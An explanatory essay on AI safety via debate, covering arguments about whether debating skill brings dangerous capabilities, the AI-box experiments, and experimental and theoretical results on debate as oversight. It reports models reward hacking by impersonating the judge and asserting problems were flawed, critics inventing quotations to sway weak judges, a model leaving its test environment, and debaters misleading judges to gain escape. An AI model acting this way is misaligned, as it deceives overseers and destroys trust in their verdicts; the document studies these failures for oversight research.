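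Shah's more basic reply was about motives. He asked whether Soares or Yudkowsky, with enough added intelligence, could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation while leaving the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he could help the aliens but wouldn't be motivated to, and Yudkowsky said much the same. Shah said the danger then requires the plan-maker to have bad motives, and he did not see why a plan-maker with acceptable motives should be nearly impossible.

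Soares agreed in his answer that the problem would be mostly solved if someone already had a powerful optimiser (a system that searches hard for whatever scores best) whose only output was plans that reach a given goal and leave people able to correct it. In his view, the hard part is aiming the optimiser.

By this point Shah and Soares agree that a system that can write a world-changing plan has the dangerous capability, but they disagree about what it will be disposed to do. Shah thinks it might turn out well even if nobody knows in advance that it will. Soares thinks nobody knows how to make it turn out well, and that it won't happen by luck. Good behaviour from today's models therefore doesn't refute the claim that useful systems will be *able* to do terrible things.

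### Why skills might spread and goals might not

The pessimists' best reason to expect abilities to arrive together is also Soares's reason for thinking that it is hard to give an AI the aims we want. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he says that patterns of thought useful in many domains are already present in the problems an AI faces. These patterns have simple mathematical forms, and training constantly exposes the AI to them. The values people want it to hold are not present in those problems, have no simple boundary, and are much further from what training rewards. Training should therefore produce general competence sooner than good aims.

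In his example, which Yudkowsky recalled for Shah, a planner has to get a laser beam from one point to another without fog scattering it. A planner that can identify fog as an obstacle would also conclude, by the same reasoning, that it should stop people from filling the room with fog. It doesn't have to be taught how to thwart people, because they are just another possible source of fog.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) restates the idea for general readers. It argues that the same machinery that makes a superintelligence work could make it dangerous, and that people would call the same behavior power-seeking in one setting and "good hustle" in another. Solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because events keep disrupting plans and only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish. On this account, it is no coincidence that early chatbots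 seemed to have no goals and were also bad at long projects. However, the claim is about superintelligence and tasks that take a long time in the world, whereas a debate can be over in ten short statements.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that training a system to drive red cars well also enables it to drive blue ones, even if it never sees one, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving them out of its training won't make it unable to drive them.

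Yudkowsky offered some evidence that abilities spread like this. The human brain has regions for vision and movement but none for designing cars, yet people design cars. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued for more general learning and Hanson for many separately trained specialities, and Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 generalised even more than his side had predicted. He also recalled a language model that trained with a window of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and went on to handle about 4,000. Ngo had suggested that a system trained only on short tasks might be unable to stay focused on long ones, which would make it safer. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, but it means that training an AI on short debates would not guarantee that it makes only short plans afterwards.

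Paint makes no difference to driving, but the car example assumes that the difference between debate and takeover matters just as little, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky allows that some impressive skills are further from danger than others. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he accepts that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of patterns from proofs and searching through them. If a machine-readable proof of one theorem would save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that.

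He and Ngo then listed what makes science riskier than theorem-proving:

- People have to read the solutions and judge them, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.
- The system has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it must model the real world at all.
- It may have to think up experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences.

Debate does poorly by this list. Yudkowsky's exception for mathematics covered an AI that would not need to explain its theorems to anyone, but a debater's job is to explain things to people. A debate about economic policy or the safety of a new AI model also requires a good model of the world. Debate looks better on experiments, because a debater can argue about results that other people collected. Yudkowsky agreed that science done only on such data might be less dangerous than active science, but he didn't think any pivotal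 act could be done that way.

It is hard to say how much weight the general claim deserves, because Yudkowsky admits that he can't fully explain it. He thinks people who don't know what two tasks have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other, and that seeing the common structure takes practice exercises he hasn't managed to write. Ngo pointed to the opposite bias, that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone ignorant of eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear. Ngo also asked whether "consequentialism" was a precise idea or just an evocative one, and what people had used it to predict in advance. Yudkowsky replied that it was more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity, and that the right question is how closely real systems resemble it. That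 seems right, but it makes the premise an empirical question about trained networks, and one person's confidence in an insight he can't pass on is weak evidence about how those networks work.

Shah objected more specifically to Soares's contrast between skills and values. He said that a great deal about human values is latent in internet text, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from values. This is a serious objection for language models, but it concerns what a debater will want and doesn't show that the debater will lack dangerous skills.

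### From tool to agent

Even if a developer managed to train a system that argued well and could do little else, somebody would soon have a reason to improve it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that "tool AIs" will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than "agent AIs". Tool AIs only compute and leave every action to people, while agent AIs learn by reinforcement to act on their own. He reasons that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. Even answering a question well involves a series of choices, such as what to look up, which calculation to run and when to stop.

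A debater makes all of those choices. Suppose two systems are arguing over whether a drug works. One can only recall what it read in training, while the other can also search for recent trials, rerun the statistics and decide which of ten possible objections is worth an hour's work. The second system will usually win because its arguments are better. A developer who wants reliable verdicts therefore has a legitimate reason to add planning and tools, and each addition brings the debater closer to being able to pursue projects of its own. The "want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech for this pressure, which comes from developers and their customers.

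*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues both that companies build agents because it makes business sense and that systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, even if nobody wants that. Its examples include an OpenAI model, o1, that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool AI could become an agent without commercial pressure. A user might ask the tool for the best realistic plan within their means. Those means include the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing they own, so the best plan may be to let it run the project. In a debate over how to carry out something difficult, "put one of us in charge" could be a winning answer, and even an honest one.

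Since 2021, companies have mostly built what Gwern expected. But his argument is about incentives, so it counts much more against the two capabilities separating by default than against developers separating them deliberately. Language models also get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed text, before they learn to act, and a developer could in principle stop training early and accept a weaker debater. We would then need to find out what that debater could still do.

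### What arguing shares with deceiving and breaking in

The pessimists can argue that debate in particular requires some of the same skills as deception. A debater and a deceiver both have to keep track of what the judge believes, what she has overlooked and which sentence would change her mind. Even an honest debater has to predict how she might misread an explanation in order to prevent it, and a system that can do this could use the same ability to mislead her.

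Debaters and intruders also both have to anticipate an opponent. A debater needs a claim that will survive the best reply, much as an intruder needs a route that will still be open after the defenders respond. Both search for a weak step, such as an inference that doesn't follow in a long argument or something the programmer forgot to check in a program. When the debate is about whether a program is secure, they are searching for the same thing, because the debater wins by finding a flaw that an attacker could use.

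In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky describes how an AI not trained for debate might begin to manipulate people. He imagines a system that has learned from video games, puzzles, robots and a vast amount of text. It has an implicit understanding of what he calls the "Things That Generate Text", meaning people. At some point it recognises that some of its problems arise in its dealings with people, and it starts to make plans that take them into account. Yudkowsky sees this as a direct outgrowth of planning around an opponent in StarCraft or a walking mushroom in Super Mario Brothers. Debate training would shorten this path considerably, because the debater's reward depends on a human judge from the first round.

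Two abilities can draw on some of the same skills and still be different. A good barrister can read a jury, anticipate the other side and find the hole in a witness's story, but very few barristers could break into a bank's computers. Intrusion takes a great deal of specific knowledge about software, which a system might never acquire by debating history or medicine, although a general language model would already have it. Debating skills overlap almost completely with those needed to deceive an overseer, only partly with those needed to break out through software, and little with those needed to seize power. The opponent in a debate also has these skills and uses them to catch the deceiver. Researchers can measure how far the skills rise together in real models, and some have.

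### The judge as a way out of the box

Boxing an AI relies on keeping its channel to the outside world narrow. In debate, that channel leads to a human judge, and influencing the judge is all a debater does. When Shah proposed training a system on people's ratings of its replies to messages, Yudkowsky first asked whether they were assuming the system was too weak for its text to threaten the world just by being read. Shah agreed to assume so for the moment. On this view, showing a system's writing to a judge is safe only below a certain level of capability, and Yudkowsky expected the systems that could save the world to be far above that level.

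Yudkowsky's own AI-box experiments are the best-known illustration. He ran the first two in 2002, with people who had said that no AI could talk them into letting it out. He played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper, in a text chat that lasted at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or other rewards outside the game. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games, after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars, and by his own account won one and lost two. He has never released the transcripts.

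Three wins in five games prove very little. The players were volunteers from a small community interested in the subject, and nobody else can examine what persuaded them. Releasing an imaginary AI also does much less harm than releasing a real one, so a gatekeeper might give in to an argument that would fail if lives were at stake. Still, the wins are evidence that a sensible person can be talked round, since a human did it using only text. The two losses suggest that a clever talker doesn't always win, at least when the talker is human.

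Debate differs from the box game in two ways that should help. A judge also hears from a second system that gains by exposing tricks, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were alone with him. Developers can also limit a judge to picking a winner, while a gatekeeper could open the box. The second protection is limited, because a debate is useful only if somebody acts on the verdict. If the verdict decides whether to run a piece of code or deploy a new model, a debater that can mislead the judge could use the verdict to escape, even though she cannot release it herself.

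## What debate has achieved so far, and with which models

Both sides assume that debate starts to help at some level of capability, and for particular tasks researchers can find out roughly where. They usually choose questions whose answers they already know, have two debaters argue over each one in front of a weaker judge, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They then compare the result with *direct answering*, in which the judge answers alone, and *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. If debate beats consultancy, having an opponent helped the judge. Beating direct answering is a harder test and matters more for the usefulness threshold, because it shows that the judge gained something from listening to the AIs at all.

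### Stories the judge could not read

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, one-turn and two-turn debates between people failed to improve judges' accuracy on it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, who could read the story while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. So in 2023, the debating skill needed for debate to help on this task lay somewhere between GPT-4's and that of a person who argues well. The researchers also warned that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, in which case the judges succeeded partly because of those debaters' mistakes.

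Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between language models helped judges answer questions correctly. Model judges were right 48 per cent of the time without a debate and 76 per cent with one. Human judges also gained 28 points, going from 60 to 88 per cent.

These are large gains, but the judges started with a severe handicap. A model choosing between two answers about a story it has never seen will be right about half the time, and almost any honest quotation will help it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that every judge tested, including the weakest, did best when it could read the text itself, so the debate was a poor substitute for the article. Experiments with hidden texts mainly test whether debaters can pass on information.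 A person who wants help with a safety plan often has all the documents already but cannot follow them, so she needs the debate to help her understand them.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind also ran the first broad test of that other gap. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, and on six of them the judge had all the text the debaters had. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of early 2024, and the study tested four models as judges.

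Debate beat consultancy throughout. Whether it beat direct answering on text-only tasks, with nothing hidden from the judge, depended on which model was judging. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than when it answered alone. GPT-3.5 did a little better, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse. The researchers thought GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the most informative judges for the question of supervising stronger systems, and interpreted their results as showing a small benefit or none.

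Even debate's advantage over consultancy came partly from the setup, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The advantage was smaller when the researchers looked only at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Compared with judges in consultancy, judges in debate were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat worse at accepting its choice when it was right. That could still be a good trade for a developer who plans to train on the verdicts, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

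*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) repeated the exercise with much stronger models. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both can win, unlike in the zero-sum game Irving and colleagues described. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and on incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

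| Task | Debater (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change from consultancy to debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
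| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The debater was stronger than the judge in all five pairs, so a stronger debater was not enough for debate to succeed. Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pair of gpt-oss models, the judge worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when only the proposer had spoken, but in only 16 to 31 per cent once a critic joined in. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of looking into it. The researchers say it is plausible but not established that these two conditions explain the results, since there were only five pairs and neither condition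 held in either unsuccessful one.

If they are right, the level of general capability a critic needs to be useful depends on the judge, because the critic must be able to find errors that the judge would miss.

Two other details are less encouraging for the theory of debate. In the successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own, so the judge had more or less adopted the critic's opinion. That is fine when the critic is trying to be right, as these critics were, but a dishonest critic could exploit a judge who defers to the better-informed party. The replies also rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Irving and colleagues expected the exchange of replies to lead to a claim the judge could settle, but here a single criticism was enough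 to decide the verdict.

### Whether stronger debaters produce better verdicts

Developers want debate to keep working as their models improve. Khan and colleagues reported that it did, with judges reaching the truth more often when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, they found that more persuasive AIs made judges less accurate. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these studies, pointed out in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the consultancy result was shaky, because the judge believed a lone consultant about 90 per cent of the time whatever it said.

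In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge whose stated confidence matched how often it was right. They then trained a Llama model to debate against itself, and measured its skill by how often it beat earlier and later versions. The judge became more accurate as the debater improved, and debate was the only arrangement in which the judge's improvement was significant. But the questions again came from QuALITY, and the judge again could not read the story.

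There is little sign that stronger debaters make judges more accurate when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues rated five debaters with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, judges became more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings differed less and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Every debater had an advantage when arguing for the truth, which supports the central claim of Irving and colleagues. But this advantage did not clearly grow with skill, which it would need to do for stronger debaters to be safer to listen to.

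The research group Arcadia Alignment approached the question differently in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They wanted to strengthen each side separately without the expense of training, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each criticism. A weaker model judged every combination. They could then calculate what would happen if a debater drew *n* attempts at random and kept the one that did best with the judge. If the attempts are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance of ending up with the attempt at rank *r* is

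(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

If a debater draws from 50 attempts, the best one has a 2 per cent chance of being selected with one draw and about an 18 per cent chance with ten. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, for the proposer or the critic simulates training that side harder.

Without a critic, selecting harder for programming solutions that pleased the judge made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Yet selecting harder for effective criticisms made no measurable difference in any of the three domains. A rebuttal raised accuracy in programming and puzzles but lowered it in formal proofs. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from better critics, because the cost of about $500 a question limited it to 28 questions and the debaters had no room to reason in private before they answered.

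Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also found that judges do better with better models, although the rate of successful oversight fell as the capability gap between the supervised system and its overseer grew. On the present evidence, stronger debaters clearly help when the judge depends on them for facts. When the judge can see everything, a competent critic helps a good deal, but making that critic stronger has not reliably added much. If that holds, anyone hoping to stay below the danger threshold could leave the most capable model out of the debate. But the finding applies to systems that were not trained on the judge's verdicts, and such training changes the results.

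### What happens when debate is used for training

The fullest test so far of debate as a training method is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's grades serve as the reward for training another. RLAIF appeals to companies because people are too slow to grade millions of answers. Its weakness is *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained learns to get high grades for bad work by fooling the grader.

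The debater was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it could not learn. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A round went as follows:

1. Alice reasons in private and writes a solution.
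2. Bob, who is the same network with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If a fraction *r* of the votes go to Alice, she earns *r* and Bob earns 1 − *r*, less any penalties for breaking rules on format or length.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared network on both performances.

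The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. In the baseline, they removed Bob and let the judge grade Alice alone.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and then fell. She learned to claim that problems were flawed, to sound authoritative, and to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions impersonated the judge or Bob. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

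This mostly did not happen with Bob present. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained her on the true answers. Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 per cent, of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers. The gain of about two points is small. The researchers put more weight on Alice's accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer who lacks the answers cannot tell when to stop training and would train the baseline past its best version without noticing.

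They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they carry no information about it. Accuracy can make a useless judge look good. If three quarters of Alice's answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 75 per cent accurate, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer under debate.

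Weaker judges needed more debate. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, a single criticism protected it less well, but letting Alice reply made up most of the loss. With the normal judge, her reply added nothing. This may be why Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals useless, since their successful judges could do most of the checking themselves. The result also mildly supports the original theory, which needs longer debates to help when judges are less able to assess the question on their own.

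In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice ended up about as accurate as before. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to train away than a tendency the model has learned.

Bob's behaviour is the main reason for caution. In early runs he could write as much as he liked, and he won almost every round by overwhelming the judge with text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy then collapsed. Limiting the criticism to 50 to 150 words fixed this, but it also stopped Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Against the weaker judge he still invented quotations, accused Alice of misreading the question and wrote in capitals. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that players in debate training will learn to hack the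 judge unless developers restrict them. They also mention a similar experiment by another team, in which accuracy improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about the critic, Bob, lying, because they would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They see Bob as a lawyer who attacks every solution as hard as he can, whether or not it is correct, and Alice learns to write solutions that survive. But Alice and Bob are the same network. Discarding Bob only means no longer giving the model his instructions, and whatever it learned about bluffing a judge remains.

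The judge can limit how well debate works. A further experiment rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side it was on. Bob could easily learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to get better at convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy. One possible remedy, described in an earlier progress update on debate (Anthropic, 2023), is to train the judge as well, on questions with known answers. No one has yet combined that with training on the scale of the DeepMind experiment.

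This study also complicates the finding that a stronger critic adds nothing. In the DeepMind researchers' preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice produced results no better than having no critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment had found such critics sufficient. The most likely reason is that picking the best of ten or twenty attempts tests a critic far less than a long training run does, because training gives Alice time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. If so, a developer who trains with debate has to improve the critic along with the model it criticises.

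### People as judges, and models as judges

The 2026 experiments described above all used models as judges, but the original hope was that debate would help people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life". Each judge chose a statement, read a debate in which each side took three short turns, and chose again. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, to see whether debate would correct it.

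Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Consultancy did not raise accuracy, which was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often, and pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

The results for model judges are more mixed than the title suggests. These are the figures for models to which the researchers gave no mistaken beliefs:

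| Judge | Before the debate | After | Significant change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Most of the larger models were already mostly right before the debate, so they had little room to improve. They were also far more accurate than the people, both before and after. Some models did benefit when the researchers instructed them to hold particular beliefs, most of all Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent. Gemma's collapse is worrying, and it matches the 2024 finding by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues that a very weak model does worse with a debate than without one. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that debate can harm the accuracy of weak model judges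 than that it affects people and machines differently in general.

Human judges improved but remained unreliable. A judge who is right 58 per cent of the time on a question with two answers does only slightly better than chance, and nobody should approve a dangerous action on that basis. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who reached 88 per cent, could rely on quotations from a real text. Carro and colleagues' judges had only the AIs' competing claims, which is closer to what a supervisor would face on a question outside her expertise. Their debaters also had to argue for assigned statements, so the results do not show whether a debater free to choose would have chosen the true one.

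A single attempt at a long computer task can run to millions of tokens, which is also a practical problem for human judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect models to do the judging, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. Models would then judge the debates that matter most for training, even though the evidence is less consistent for model judges than for human ones.

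### Questions without an answer key

In DeepMind's experiment, debate improved the training signal in competition mathematics with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, which is well short of the strongest models of late 2026. This is good evidence that debate can be useful for this purpose with relatively weak models. Elasky and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion for grading code and puzzles, although not for every pair of models. A company that uses AI graders could act on these findings now.

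The threshold is much harder to locate for the questions on which Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed, such as whether a plan for building a safe AI will work. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a debate, so they choose tasks where a computer or a reference book can supply it. Even these tasks are running out. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post from the same project as Elasky and colleagues' paper, lists several standard test sets that the researchers had to abandon, some because the models already solved nearly every problem and others because the official answers were too often wrong.

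DeepMind's design is the closest to the real situation because it withheld the answers from training. But the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the new problems by itself, and Alice's best result was about 75 per cent. A person judging a debate about a superhuman system's plans would be much further behind the system. Mathematics also gives an honest critic something definite to point to. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect that on questions without this, a judge will find it substantially harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk. They consider extending debate to those questions the most important open problem.

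Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest starting with small models trained by debate on questions of judgement, and using the answers of a much stronger model, kept out of the training, as a proxy for the correct ones. That would test debate on questions the small judge cannot settle but the stronger model can. The experiments have not measured a threshold for questions that no available person or model can settle.

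## How strong a debater must be when the judge cannot check the answer

For questions that nobody can settle, theorists have studied the usefulness threshold without experiments. They fix the rules of a debate, assume the judge is reliable about small enough questions, and work out how much computing power an honest debater needs to win. Their answer has changed a good deal since 2018 and depends on the kind of argument the debaters are having.

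### What perfect debaters could settle

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to compare a judge who reads one answer with a judge who hears a debate. Both judges are limited to polynomial time, which means their work may grow as the square or cube of the question's length, for example, but does not double with every added letter.

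A judge who reads an answer and its proof can settle the problems in the class NP. Sudoku is an example, since a very large grid can be extremely hard to fill in but anyone can check a finished one. A judge who hears a debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes questions such as whether the first player in a complicated board game can force a win within a set number of moves.

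A claim that the first player can force a win in a game may have no short proof, because a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to check the whole strategy. Alice claims that the first player wins and plays that side, Bob plays the other, and the judge looks at the final position. But that position settles the question only if both have played perfectly. With ten possible moves at each turn, twenty turns allow 10²⁰ different games, and a player without a shortcut would have to search through them. The 2018 theorem assumes debaters that can do this. No real system can, so the theorem doesn't establish how strong an honest debater has to be in practice.

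### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed that assumption for one kind of question. If solving a problem takes *T* steps of reasoning, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps under the paper's rules, not much more than solving the problem alone would take. For a million-step problem, that is about twenty million steps, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is, and the honest debater wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

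In the simplest version, one debater writes out its whole line of reasoning, the other repeats the work and points to a wrong step, and a person checks only that step. Extra computing power does not help a dishonest debater, because a false step is still false however cleverly the debater chose it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person could supervise its training by reading a few sentences per contract, whatever the contract's length.

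The need for a full written record is a limitation, because much expert judgement does not come with one. The debater must produce a chain of reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time, and the honest side must be able to predict accurately what a person would say about each step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

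### An argument with one hidden error

In the original form of debate, the players split a claim into parts and follow only one of them, so they don't have to go through the full record. This shortcut makes debate vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments so long and tangled that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty step.

Suppose Alice defends a false theorem with a proof of 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. She divides the proof into four parts of 256 steps and claims that each is correct. Bob picks a part to dispute, Alice divides it into four, and after five rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. Bob knows the theorem is false because he has tested it another way, but he cannot see where the proof fails. If he guesses, he reaches the wrong step one time in 1,024 and otherwise loses.

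Bob could check every step of a 1,024-step proof before the debate. But Alice has to state only the parts along the path that the debate follows, and each extra round makes the implied proof four times as long. After thirty rounds, she has made 120 short statements about a proof of more than a billion billion steps. Bob has to find the error, which may take a billion billion checks without a shortcut, while Alice doesn't need to know where it is. The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct proof.

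The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives an example from Beth Barnes. Alice claims that a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. She splits the possible factors into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. If the number is 8,051, Bob soon discovers that it equals 83 × 97 and picks the range that contains 83. But if the number is the product of two randomly chosen primes, each hundreds of digits long, Bob has no such reply. Both debaters can run a standard test, Miller–Rabin, which quickly shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal a factor. Nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer, so Bob knows that Alice is lying but cannot show which range contains a factor.

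RSA encryption relies on the same difficulty, so a Bob who could win this debate could also break RSA. In this case, at least, plain debate can be reliable only if the debater has a dangerous ability. Obfuscation has also occurred in practice, arising spontaneously in the experiments that Barnes wrote up in 2020.

### Asking the opponent for odds

The 2025 paper introduces prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a person judges the final part. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's mistake if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

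In the first round of the false proof, Bob knows that one of the four parts is wrong but not which, so he gives each a probability of 75 per cent. Alice doesn't know either. If she says that he is too low about some part, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the other time. On average she gets

¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

An Alice with a correct proof would know that all four parts are true and would gain 0.25 every time. (The actual rules spread the payments over several rounds, but the principle is the same.)

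Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using computing power comparable to Alice's, can always find estimates that she cannot improve on by more than a small amount on average. But the computing power Bob needs includes a constant factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice must split her claims into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on a particular one.

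The method is also limited because Bob can claim that exactly one of the 1,024 steps is wrong without saying which, and that each step is therefore 99.9 per cent likely to be right. If Alice's proof is correct, his estimate for each step is off by only about 0.001, so the judge would need roughly a thousand checks to tell whether the proof contains an error.

The theorem therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts change the probability of the whole only slightly. A proof that collapses if any one step fails is about as unstable as an argument can be. If Alice can't find a stable argument for her claim, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. This makes the protocol cautious but useless for such claims. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers, now among the paper's authors, found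 and corrected the mistake.

### A limit on any set of rules

A newer protocol uses random checks in place of Bob's probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a claim about published research. Suppose there are 99 papers on a question, both debaters agree that the majority decides, and Alice says that 66 of the papers support her. If the majority is really against her, at least 17 of those 66 do not support her. By picking one of the 66 at random, Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her.

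If she had instead claimed 50 of the 99, one bad paper would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him win at once by objecting that the argument is too delicate.

Li and colleagues measure delicacy with a number, ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority. For a claim that needs all its parts to be true, it equals the number of parts. If each paper rests on further evidence and the debate goes down *d* levels, one run catches a lying Alice with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so catching her reliably would take several thousand runs. If each claim rests on 99 items, checking everything across five levels would take about 9.5 billion checks.

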